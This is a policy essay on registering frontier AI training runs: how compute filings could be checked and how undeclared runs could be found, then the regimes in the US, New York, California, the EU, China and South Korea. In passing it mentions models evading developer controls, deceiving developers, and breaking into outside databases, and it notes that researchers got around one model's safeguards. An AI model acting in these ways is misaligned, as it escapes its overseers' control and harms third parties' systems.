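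The duty to check the register does much less about people who download a model, because they can skip the check and their copy keeps working after a suspension. Hadfield leaves open whether a business should have to check an open-weight model that it runs only for itself, and describes such models as "considerably smaller than GPT4". That was already out of date by training compute, since Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, took almost twice as much as the estimate for GPT-4. It would make sense to also require sites that host weights to check the register before they offer a large model for download. People who want to do harm may then find fewer places to get an unregistered model.

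An "off-switch" also makes registration more like licensing. A register that only records entries can hardly keep a newcomer out of the market, but if no business may use a model until it has a certificate, a delay in issuing one has the same effect as a refusal, and large companies can wait longer than small ones. The office should therefore issue the certificate automatically once the form is complete, and suspension should be a separate decision that the developer can appeal.

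The worry that registration would favor incumbents deserves some weight. *Frontier AI Regulation* concedes that regulation can increase their power, and several of its contributors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. When the 2023 proposal came out, Hadfield had been advising OpenAI on policy since 2018. These ties don't make the proposals wrong, and a short form with an automatic certificate gives incumbents little protection. But smaller developers should help decide what goes on the form, because each extra field is a proportionally larger burden for them.

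### Who can read the register

A complete register would be worth stealing because it would show competitors how the leading models work and foreign governments how well each company guards its weights. The test results might be the most dangerous part, since a description of how testers got a model to help with a weapon would also show others how to do it.

All three proposals keep the entries confidential for this reason. Hadfield compares the register to a tax office, which sees a company's accounts without publishing them. Under the plan by McKernon and colleagues, the public could find out only whether a given model is registered. They argue that confidentiality also makes the register easier to set up, because companies will resist it less and fewer legal questions have to be settled first.

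But governments lose secrets too. McKernon and colleagues cite the 2015 breach of the US government's personnel office, in which hackers based in China compromised 22.1 million records. *Frontier AI Regulation* recommends collecting only what is clearly necessary, deleting it on a schedule and letting few people see it. For the riskiest test results, the form could contain just the conclusion, and officials could read the details at the company's office. A thief who broke into the register would still learn which models are dangerous, but not how to elicit the dangerous behavior.

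Because the filings are confidential, outsiders also cannot tell whether the office reads them or acts on them. The US pathogen program went thirteen years without publishing annual statistics, and it is much easier to judge now that it publishes them. An AI register could publish the number of filings, late filings, inspections and penalties each year without revealing how any model works.

### Checking the size of a declared run

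The easiest way for officials to check a filing is to compare two calculations of the training compute. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers make one from the chips and one from the model's design, as Larkfield did. The results normally agree to within a factor of two, and Erben and colleagues suggest treating a gap of more than tenfold as evidence that the developer has broken the rules.

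The comparison is good at catching mistakes, such as counting inactive parameters, but poor at catching fraud, as Erben and colleagues acknowledge, because the same company supplies both figures and can make them match. A tenfold tolerance is also very loose, as large as the gap between the EU and American thresholds.

McKernon and colleagues want the reported compute to be within 10% of an independent assessment, which is realistic only if the developer and the assessor use the same method. For Llama 3.1 405B, the simple formula for counting operations gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a more detailed count gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. But an estimate based on the chips used could differ from both by far more than 10%, even if everyone reports honestly. The law should make either the operation count or the chip-based estimate the official figure and use the other as a cross-check.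 Erben and colleagues favour the chip-based estimate because it is simple to calculate and does not depend on the training technique.

Officials can recalculate a training run's compute from the average number of chips in use, their utilisation and the total running time. They do not need a log from every chip. For a cluster of 100,000 chips, the full record would be enormous, and it would be full of interruptions because some piece of hardware fails about every half hour.

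Cloud records are the best independent evidence when the developer rents its chips. For billing, the cloud company already records how many chips each customer uses and for how long. Officials can multiply the number of chips by their speed, the rental time and a typical utilisation to estimate the most compute the customer could have used. A customer that had tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for three months was probably training a large model. The cloud company does not have to reveal the model's design or data for this calculation.

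The evidence is less independent when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group, as they do at Google. If a developer uses several cloud companies, no single bill shows the whole run. Erben and colleagues doubt that the EU's AI Act gives officials authority to demand these records. They suggest that developers could ask their cloud company to supply them voluntarily as proof of compliance.

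**Power use** provides a rougher check. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so Larkfield's 36,000 chips need about 25 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment. If the company had declared only 12,000 chips, its electricity use would be about three times what officials expected. But many data centres do several jobs at once, and the meter does not show which of them was training. Power use is therefore better for spotting a large understatement than for confirming an exact number of chips.

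**On-site audits** can go further. *Frontier AI Regulation* suggests that regulators may need the power to demand information, visit sites and require audits. An auditor could count the chips, compare them with invoices, read the job schedule and interview engineers separately. The count shows how large a run could have been, but to learn what the chips computed, the auditor needs the company's records, which a dishonest company could alter.

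Chips that kept a tamper-proof log of their work would largely solve this problem. Erben and colleagues describe a proposal for inspectors to read such logs regularly, but they say the technology is not ready and would need cooperation from chipmakers and governments around the world. For now, auditors have to look for inconsistencies between records that different people keep.

McKernon and colleagues want the government to run the register itself, so that officials learn the technology and conflicts of interest are avoided. They cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and Boeing's role in certifying its own aircraft as examples of such conflicts. Similar conflicts could arise if developers chose and paid their own auditors. A government without enough staff to do every audit could choose the auditor and bill the developer.

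Audits are expensive, so officials need a way to choose whom to audit. They could look for models that perform much better than their declared compute would suggest. This would also flag many honest developers, including DeepSeek when it released R1, so a surprising score justifies some questions. The answers may be useful even when the filing is accurate, because officials learn that a given ability now takes less compute to achieve.

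Employees are probably the best protection against deliberate fraud. A large run involves many engineers at the developer, and often at a cloud company too, and some of them will know if a filing is false. Erben and colleagues recommend a secure channel for anonymous reports and protection from retaliation for people who give their names. These measures cost little compared with inspections, and they may deter managers from lying, since a colleague could report them.

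### Finding a run that nobody declared

Officials have no figures to check if the developer never files. They have to start from the hardware instead. The number of H100s needed for a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, at 40% utilisation, is:

chips = 10^26 ÷ [(9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10^6 seconds)] ≈ 29,000

That many chips fill a large data centre and cost hundreds of millions of dollars to buy. Smaller runs need proportionally fewer chips.

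| Size of run | H100s needed for 100 days | Power for the chips alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 20 megawatts |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 2 megawatts |
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 200 kilowatts |
| 10^23 FLOP | 29 | 20 kilowatts |

Very few organisations could hide the largest of these runs from their own government. The smallest needs four ordinary AI servers, and thousands of companies and universities have that much equipment for legitimate reasons. Newer chips are faster, so the number needed for each size of run will keep falling.

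**A chip inventory** would record who owns the large clusters. The manufacturer would report the first buyer, the buyer and seller would both confirm any resale, and owners would report chips they scrap or lose. Governments could start with public information. Erben and colleagues note that Meta announced it was acquiring 350,000 H100s, enough for twelve runs of this size at once. Officials could also require chip sellers to report large orders, and look for undeclared data centres in satellite images and electricity records.

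An inventory of computing clusters needs a size threshold low enough to include those that could carry out a large training run. Biden's order set the threshold at 10^20 operations per second, equal to about 100,000 H100s. A cluster just below that size could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days at 40% utilisation. The threshold would have to be below 3 × 10^19 operations per second to include every cluster that could complete the run in 100 days.

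An inventory of who owns AI chips gives officials a short list of organisations that could have carried out a large training run. Owning the chips doesn't prove that an organisation did so, since companies also use them to answer users' questions. Officials can ask the organisations that have filed nothing what they used their chips for, and compare the answers with other evidence.

**Customer checks** do the same for rented chips. A cloud company would have to establish who a large customer is, who ultimately owns it and what it wants the computing for. Banks already do this to prevent money laundering. The check should apply to everything that one owner rents, because a limit for each account would miss a customer who spreads its computing across several. It must also exempt small customers, or cloud companies would collect a great deal of private information about people who could never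 train a frontier model.

A training run spread over several sites is harder to notice, because each site looks like an ordinary data centre and no single cloud company sees the total. Officials would have to combine records from different companies, which they can do within their own country if the law allows it. But such runs are also harder to organise and involve more people who might report them.

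Foreign runs are the largest gap in a government's ability to check filings. About three-quarters of the world's data centres are outside Europe, Erben and colleagues report, so the EU would depend on other governments for most inspections and cloud records. Even the United States cannot inspect a data centre in a country that refuses. Intelligence agencies may learn of a large cluster, but they will find it harder to tell what it is training.

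Developers may also move abroad to avoid having to file. A company can escape a rule that applies to training in the country by training elsewhere, but a rule that applies to selling there is harder to escape, because the company would lose its customers in that country. This is another reason to require both filings, and to apply the first to any developer that intends to sell in the country, wherever it trains.

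Developers that want customers cannot hide a frontier model for long, because they have to announce it. If the model rivals the best ones and is not in the register, officials will know which developer to contact. Runs are most likely to stay hidden when a company or government keeps the model to itself. The worst case for misuse is a developer abroad that trains a model in secret and then publishes the weights for free. It has no sales to lose, and officials may not learn of the run until the model is ready to download.

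## Which governments already keep such registers, and what is filed?

As of December 2026, no government is known to keep a working register of large training runs. The United States came closest under Biden's order, which made developers report planned runs, but that duty lasted only about a year. New York has begun to register large developers. The European Union requires notice of individual models, and China registers chatbots and similar services. South Korea imposes a duty based on training compute, though it may not apply to any model yet. California and Illinois rely mainly on documents that companies publish.

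| Regime | Trigger | What the government receives | What the public can see | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order, 2023–2025 | A planned or current run above 10^26 FLOP, or a very large cluster | Plans, security measures, holders of the weights, test results | Nothing | Up to $10,000 or a year in prison for wilful refusal |
| New York, from January 2027 | A model above 10^26 FLOP and revenue above $500 million | Company names, addresses, owners and contacts | A list of developers | $1,000 a day |
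| California, since January 2026 | A model above 10^26 FLOP; some duties also need revenue above $500 million | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | Safety frameworks and a report on each released model | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU, since August 2025 | A model that has passed 10^25 FLOP or is going to | A notice within two weeks, and more on request | A list of models, once the Commission publishes it | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
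| China, since 2022 | A public service that could influence opinion | A self-assessment and, for generative AI, test materials | Names and filing numbers | Warnings, small fines or suspension |
| South Korea, since January 2026 | A model above 10^26 FLOP that meets further conditions | Results of risk assessment and mitigation | Nothing specified | Up to 30 million won for defying an order to comply |

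### The federal duty that lasted a year

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023 and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting reports. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. A company conducting or planning a run above the threshold had to describe the project and its protection against intruders. It also had to report who owned and held the weights, how it guarded them, and how the model had performed in safety tests, according to a 2024 review of AI registers by the research group Convergence Analysis. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and computing power.

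In principle, this was well designed to deal with misuse, because reporting began before training and covered custody of the weights as well as the model's abilities.

The department sent companies a pilot survey in early 2024, and in September it proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. Companies would have had to notify the department of any training run above 10^26 FLOP that was under way or planned to start within six months. They would then have had 30 days to answer the department's questions. After reporting once, a company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters, so that officials could distinguish it from one that had forgotten to file. The department expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies. The proposed rule left out the order's lower threshold for biology models.

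A quarterly timetable is a little slow for training runs. Reports for the first quarter would have been due on 15 April. If a company decided on a run in late January and began it on 1 February, the department might not have heard of it for ten weeks. Answers to the department's questions could then have arrived after a 90-day run had finished. Most frontier developers plan further ahead, so they would usually have had to report their runs in time under the six-month rule. A duty to file before each run would have avoided the problem altogether.

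The rule was still a proposal when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The department never published the number of reports it received, so companies' compliance is hard to judge. Grok-3, the first model known to pass the threshold, came out a month after the repeal, but xAI must have planned the training run, and probably carried out most of it, while the order was in force, so at least one company should have had something to report.

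The federal government now depends largely on developers' voluntary cooperation. In October 2026 the White House and several leading companies released a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, describes it as voluntary and a path toward self-regulation, and considers it a positive step in many ways. But it can't replace a register, because the developers officials most need to hear about may not sign it.

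### New York's register of developers

Of the three state laws on frontier AI, only New York's is known to include something that the state's own officials call registration. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley. From 1 January 2027, section 1428 of the state's General Business Law bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York, even in part, without a current disclosure statement on file.

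The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model that it intends to take past that figure, so it cannot wait until the run is over to comply. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

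The statement itself is short. According to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the company must give:

- every name under which it does business
- the address of its headquarters and of each office in New York
- its owners
- three people whom officials can contact

The most detailed rules concern ownership. A privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or has done so in the past five years. A publicly traded company must list only owners of 50% or more, and many have no such owner. These rules could help officials discover that a foreign government or a sanctioned investor owns a stake in a private laboratory, but they don't cover what the laboratory is building.

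The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or a model changes owner. It must also pay a share of the running costs of the office in the Department of Financial Services that receives the statements. This funding could make the office less vulnerable to budget disputes than the US pathogen program.

The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. After notice and a hearing, it can fine a company $1,000 for each day that it fails to file or leaves false information uncorrected. A company that never filed would owe $365,000 a year, or 0.07% of the minimum revenue at which the rule applies. That is too little to worry a frontier developer, but the required statement is so short that a developer has little reason to refuse to file it.

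Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) put the fines at up to $1 million, and $3 million for repeat offences. Those figures come from a separate section, which lets the attorney general sue a large developer over matters such as a missing incident report, a misleading statement about catastrophic risk or a breach of its own safety framework. That section also covers failing to "transmit a compliant document" required by the Act. The attorney general could argue that this includes the disclosure statement, in which case the higher fines would apply to registration too. No court has yet had the chance to rule on this.

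#### What New York would learn about a run

The register lists developers, not models or training runs, so a developer can make changes that matter for misuse without updating its statement. Suppose Larkfield AI, the invented company from the specimen filing, earns enough to be a large developer. It files its statement in December 2026 because of an earlier model. When it starts training Heron-2 in March, its name, offices and owners are unchanged, so it has nothing to update. In April it decides to add genetic sequences to the training data and to publish the weights, and neither decision affects the statement.

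Officials would learn more from other parts of the Act, but later. The bill text published by the New York State Senate requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The report must give the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outsiders took part. Larkfield could wait to publish all of this until the day it opened hosted access in September.

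Its plan to publish the weights in November might not require a second report, because the duty applies to a new model or a "substantially modified" one, and Heron-2 would be the same model in November as in September. Yet an official concerned with the spread of weights would need advance notice of their release more than of any other change.

Large developers must also send the office a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries are probably the office's best chance of learning about a powerful model before its release. But they cover what could go wrong inside the company, such as a model evading its controls, and developers need not disclose when their next training run will begin or how large it will be.

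New York may be able to close some of these gaps without a new law. Section 1428 requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office", and the Act gives the office power to make rules. The office could add a field for planned runs or for how a company intends to release its models. Developers might object that the legislature listed the contents and that officials cannot turn a company register into a model register. It would still be worth trying, because one extra line would give New York the advance notice that the federal government gave up in 2025.

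#### Progress so far

EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the registration portal opened on 10 November 2026, according to the Department of Financial Services. Large developers have until 1 January 2027 to register. The duty to publish a list takes effect the same day, so there is no official list yet to check compliance against.

The office is new and small. Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that its first full-time hire came only in September, seven weeks before the portal opened. On 17 November the attorney general, Letitia James, announced a separate unit to enforce the Act and other AI safety laws, which was still hiring. A handful of staff can manage a list of perhaps a dozen companies but would struggle to check what those companies report about their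 models. Section 1428 also gives them no power to inspect a data centre or demand a cloud company's records.

The Act also applies to companies outside the state. To "deploy" a model means to make it available to someone else for use, modification or copying, so a foreign company that publishes weights for New Yorkers to download is arguably deploying its model there and should register if it is large enough. However, a company with no office or customers in New York has little reason to fear a penalty of $1,000 a day, and many open-weight developers won't have to register because their revenue is too low or they trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

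### California and Illinois

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, covers much the same companies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes the scope of the two laws as largely identical after Hochul's amendments. Large developers in California must publish a safety framework, review it every year, and publish a report with each new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, and report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

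California does not require companies to register before they train or sell anything. The quarterly summaries come closest to registration, since companies must file them with an authority and keep them up to date or face a fine. But officials would have to work out from companies' websites which ones are covered. The reports on released models form a sort of unofficial register, scattered across those sites, which leaves out models that companies keep for their own use.

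Illinois has followed with Senate Bill 315, which takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes this law and the other two as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. On that description, the Illinois law is closer to California's approach than to New York's disclosure statement.

The three laws resemble each other partly because the stricter bills failed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which follows state legislation up to June 2026, finds that the laws that passed were modest and mirrored what the industry already did. The New York legislature's own findings likewise describe safety frameworks as an established practice among the major developers. Because the laws followed existing practice, they were easy to pass and obey, and they mostly collect information companies had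 already decided to produce.

All three states also expect federal rules eventually. Developers can meet some of the state duties by following a federal standard that is about as strict, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). In New York this option covers incident reports but not the disclosure statement, and a company that uses it must still send the state a copy of each report.

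#### Which incidents count

The theft of a model is the most important event for a register aimed at misuse to record. But New York and California count theft of the weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer that finds its weights have been copied to a server abroad need not report the theft as such an incident until somebody is hurt. By contrast, an American laboratory that loses a vial of anthrax must report the loss immediately, even if nobody is hurt.

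Incidents that models cause on their own may also fall outside the definition. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report *Trust but Verify*, note that models have already exploited unknown software flaws and broken into outside databases. Under the New York definition, such a break-in counts if it causes catastrophic harm, meaning more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage. It also counts if the developer loses control and someone is hurt, or if the model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An ordinary intrusion into another company's files probably meets none of these tests. Singer and colleagues want California to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and revising the definition seems the obvious first step.

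#### How well companies have complied

There are no official figures on compliance yet. California is due to publish its first annual summary of incidents in 2027, and New York in 2028. Both summaries will be anonymized, so outsiders will learn how many incidents there were but perhaps not whose models were involved.

The main dispute is over whether anyone can check what companies say. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stronger rules, argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. The state would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Singer and colleagues are more hopeful, describing the law as "trust but verify", an approach in which companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence while public bodies check the claims.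 One contributor, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-wrote the 2023 proposal for a national register and has since joined Anthropic.

So far ARI seems closer to the truth about verification. Even Singer and colleagues say that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models, and in November 2026 they were still advising the state on basic questions such as which companies to cover and how detailed a framework should be. Ideally these would have been settled before the first filings, although a law this new could hardly have answered them all.

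In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, used OpenAI's published framework to accuse the company of breaking the law with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model as highly capable at cyberattacks, and the group said the framework therefore required safeguards that the company had not put in place. OpenAI answered that those safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also act on its own over long periods, and that this one had not shown it could. The group needed a public framework to make the accusation, but the dispute was over how to interpret a document that OpenAI had written and could rewrite, which is a weak basis for enforcement.

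New York could share the reports it receives with other states, since the Act lets its office pass confidential reports to other government bodies. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests doing this through a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

### The European Union's two-week notice

The EU's AI Act comes closer to registering runs. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the compute used to train its model passes 10^25 FLOP, or after it becomes known that it will. The second condition is more useful because it can apply earlier. Commission guidelines from July 2025 tell developers to estimate total training compute before the main training run, so a company planning a very large model should notify the Commission at the start of that run or earlier.

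Heron-2 illustrates the difference. At its planned pace of 1.11 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, it would pass the EU threshold after:

90 days × 10^25 ÷ (1.11 × 10^26) ≈ 8 days

Larkfield knows from its plans that the model will pass the threshold by a wide margin, so the two weeks should have started before training did. If they began only when the run passed the threshold, the notice could arrive 22 days into the run. A smaller developer that ends up just above the threshold after unplanned fine-tuning would have good reason to file much later.

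The notice must show that the model meets the test, mostly by estimating its compute. The developer can also argue that the model does not pose a systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can reject that argument. Officials can then ask for technical documentation covering the model's design, training data, compute and safety tests. A model with openly published weights gets no exemption above the threshold.

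Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also promise to give the Commission their safety framework and, normally by the time a model goes on sale, a report on its abilities, its risks and the reasons for releasing it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, while Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. A company that has not signed must still obey the law and show in some other way that it does.

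The EU also takes a broader view of incidents than New York does, but with a weaker legal basis. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that the Act defines serious incidents in terms of AI systems, meaning finished products, which fits poorly with the models underneath them. The Commission's guidelines also count serious cybersecurity breaches of a model or its physical infrastructure, which would plausibly include the theft of weights even if nobody was hurt. But the guidelines are not binding, and a company could challenge the Commission's reading in court.

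The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current, while protecting trade secrets. Neither the list nor a count of notifications appears to be public as of December 2026. By Epoch AI's count, a complete list would have dozens of entries. Part of the delay may be legitimate, since models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Even a list of names alone would be valuable, because researchers could compare it with their own estimates and ask why a large model was missing.

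Regulators have been able to impose fines since August 2026. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the maximum is €15 million, more than 40 times what New York could fine it for going a year without a disclosure statement. For the largest technology companies, the maximum is 3% of turnover, which amounts to billions.

People often confuse this register with the Act's separate EU database of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a place at school. Convergence Analysis calls the database fairly lightweight and expects it to work mainly as a directory of contacts. It records how organisations use AI, regardless of how much compute is involved, so it would reveal little about who is training a frontier model.

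### China's filing system

China has the oldest and by far the busiest system. It began in March 2022 with recommendation algorithms, which choose what users see on a video app or a shopping site, and later grew to cover synthetic media and generative AI. Providers must file if their service has "public opinion properties" or could mobilise people. Convergence Analysis reports that an algorithm filing includes the provider's name, the field of use and a self-assessment, and is due within ten days of launch.

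Since August 2023, a company has had to complete a separate, more demanding filing before offering a chatbot to the public in mainland China. It files through the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and submits a safety assessment, its terms of service, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a bank of test questions. A 2024 technical standard requires at least 10,000 keywords and 2,000 test questions. It also requires at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those it is asked.

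Most of this testing concerns what a chatbot says. The standard lists threats to state power and "core socialist values" first, followed by discrimination and violations of business secrets and personal rights. Convergence Analysis concludes that the system is mainly a tool for keeping algorithms in line with the Communist Party's political and social aims. Training compute plays no part in the system, so a small model behind a popular app needs a filing, while a huge model that never reaches the Chinese public may not.

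The CAC publishes the name of each generative AI service, the company behind it and a filing number, which the service must display to its users. It had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024 and about 750 by the end of 2025. Companies that build an app on someone else's registered model follow a simpler local procedure, and several hundred had done so by then. The separate list of algorithms has thousands of entries. No Western register of AI is close to this size, so China has at least shown that a government can process filings on this scale.

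The Chinese word for the procedure, *bei'an*, means putting something on record, but for chatbots it works more like a licence. Baidu unveiled its Ernie Bot in March 2023 and could not open it to everyone until 31 August, after regulators had cleared a first group of companies. In June 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the CAC was holding up an application by Apple and Alibaba to bring AI features to Chinese iPhones. Such a delay keeps a service off the market without a formal refusal, which leaves the company little chance of appealing.

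The formal penalties are mild by comparison. The 2022 algorithm rules provide for a warning and then a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, roughly $1,400 to $14,000. Officials can also order a provider to suspend its service, which matters much more than the fine to a company with millions of users.

China's filing duty applies only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so it can keep a chatbot from people there without stopping the spread of the model's weights. The 2023 rules exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. A company that posts weights on a foreign site for anyone to download therefore seems to need a filing only if it also runs a chatbot in mainland China. DeepSeek does run one, but the chatbot's filing doesn't affect the copies of R1 that people elsewhere have already downloaded.

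### South Korea's compute threshold

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, includes a duty based on training compute. Companies must identify, assess and reduce the risks of a qualifying model throughout its life, set up a system to monitor for accidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The government's decree sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and limits the duty to models that use the most advanced technology and could widely affect people's lives and safety.

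These extra conditions may leave the register empty. When the law took effect, the ministry reportedly said that no model in the world yet met all of them, even though Grok 4 is well past the compute threshold. A test of "most advanced technology" is also open to dispute, which removes the main advantage of a compute threshold, that a company can calculate for itself whether it has crossed it. If the ministry wants to hear about frontier models, it would do better to let compute alone trigger a short notice and use the other conditions to decide who has to do more.

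Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in South Korea whom officials can hold responsible. But the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least a year, and after that a company that ignored an order to comply could be fined at most 30 million won, or about $20,000.

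## Does registration give a government the legal power to stop a release?

Registration does not by itself give a government the power to stop a release. Officials learn from a filing whom to contact about a model, but a developer that has filed a complete entry can release the model unless some other law forbids it. A government can also have the power to stop a release without keeping a register. In 2026 the US government, which has no register, took one company's models away from the public and delayed another's. The European Union has an explicit power to take a model off the market but is not known to have used it.

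A duty to file forbids little, as New York's RAISE Act shows. The state bars large developers that have not filed a disclosure statement, but a developer can lift the ban by submitting the form, and officials cannot reject the form over poor safety test results. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have gone further by barring large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped that rule.

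A register still makes a stop power easier to use. Suppose Larkfield, the invented company, tells officials on 20 April that it will publish Heron-2's weights in November. The officials then have more than six months to test the model, hear the company's side and decide. If they first learn of the plan when the download link appears, the same legal power is much less useful.

### The American framework for review before release

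In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and the White House began work on an executive order. An early draft reportedly asked developers to share certain models with the government for up to 90 days before release. President Trump withdrew the draft on 21 May, reportedly because it might make it harder for American companies to compete with Chinese ones, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026).

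Trump signed a milder version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. According to Just Security, an online law journal, the order directs the National Security Agency to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers may then ask whether an unreleased model qualifies (Reddy, 2026, *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*). *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) calls section 3(c) the most important clause because it states that nothing in the order authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

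Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, reports that the department imposed the controls through an "is-informed" letter after researchers found ways around the models' safeguards. Such a letter tells a single company that it needs a licence to export a product, even if the general rules do not require one. Commerce sent one to Nvidia in 2022 about selling its A100 and H100 chips to China. The public has since regained access to Fable, and Anthropic released a newer version in November.

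OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but on 26 June, at the government's request, it began with a small group of partners and told the government who they were. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. Based on the account in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the request delayed the broad launch by about 12 days.

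The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking, in *The Many Open Questions* in the legal journal Lawfare, which models the framework covers and who may read it. Lawfare's headline calls the arrangement "de facto" licensing. Adam Conner also wrote the piece for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, so the two articles are one person's argument, although Conner says experts across the political spectrum share the description.

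#### How solid the legal basis is

Another Just Security article argued that the administration could not lawfully require permits without a statute, that the order invokes none, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. That seems right about the order. But the government used export controls against Anthropic instead of the order, and those do rest on a statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

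That statute doesn't fit chatbots well. It covers goods, software and technology that leave the country or reach foreign nationals inside it, and a person who chats with a hosted model never receives the weights. Older Commerce guidance treated using software on a provider's computers as a service, not an export of the software. Anthropic might therefore have had a good argument that the department had overreached. But it would have been hard to get a court to consider that argument, because the 2018 law exempts export decisions from the usual court review of agency decisions. The remaining claims are mainly constitutional ones and the claim that officials went beyond the statute altogether.

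OpenAI's case involved even less law. As far as outsiders know, the company would have broken no rule by launching GPT-5.6 in full, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. On the ladder from notification to prohibition, this is voluntary notification with an unpredictable penalty, which may have much the same effect as a licence on a company that depends on the government's goodwill.

Conner objects to officials using this power in secret, not to the government having it, and concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Officials acting in secret could favour a company in which the president's family had invested, or give one political party early access to a model before an election. Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. The argument is strong even for someone who trusts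 the present officials, because their successors will have the same powers.

#### What it covers, and open weights

The order's test measures hacking ability, so a model that helped people make pathogens but was unremarkable at hacking might not be covered. Developers also cannot work out for themselves whether they are covered, because the test is classified. Even so, the NYU Stern article describes the test as the foundation a mandatory system would need.

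Nothing public explains how the framework treats open-weight models. The order's disclaimer covers "publication" and "distribution" as well as release, which suggests that the White House did not mean to require permission to publish weights. Both known interventions concerned models offered through hosted access. Just Security's main criticism, that a voluntary scheme cannot bind a developer that would rather not take part, applies most strongly to open weights. A company that intends to publish a dangerous model has strong reasons not to take part, and its mistake would be the hardest to correct.

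### Export controls and published weights

The Commerce Department made the first attempt to control weights directly in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. Its "AI diffusion" rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Most companies had until 15 May to comply. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule and would not enforce it, so nobody ever needed a licence.

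The rule did not apply to published weights, because Commerce judged that the economic and social benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks for the time being. The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open ones, since restricting them would achieve little when anyone could download a better model. The control would therefore have loosened automatically each time a developer published a stronger open model.

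This exemption follows a general principle in American export law that software anyone may obtain and pass on counts as "published" and is mostly not subject to the controls. A developer that has received an is-informed letter may therefore need a licence to give its weights to one customer in France, but could argue that it needs none to post them for the whole world. Commerce would surely dispute that reading, but the letter is a much weaker tool against a company determined to publish its weights than against one that sells access.

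Officials could close the gap by narrowing the exemption, as they did in 2020 for files that are ready to load into a 3D printer to make a gun frame. Those files stay under export control even after someone posts them online. So far, Commerce has not done the same for weights.

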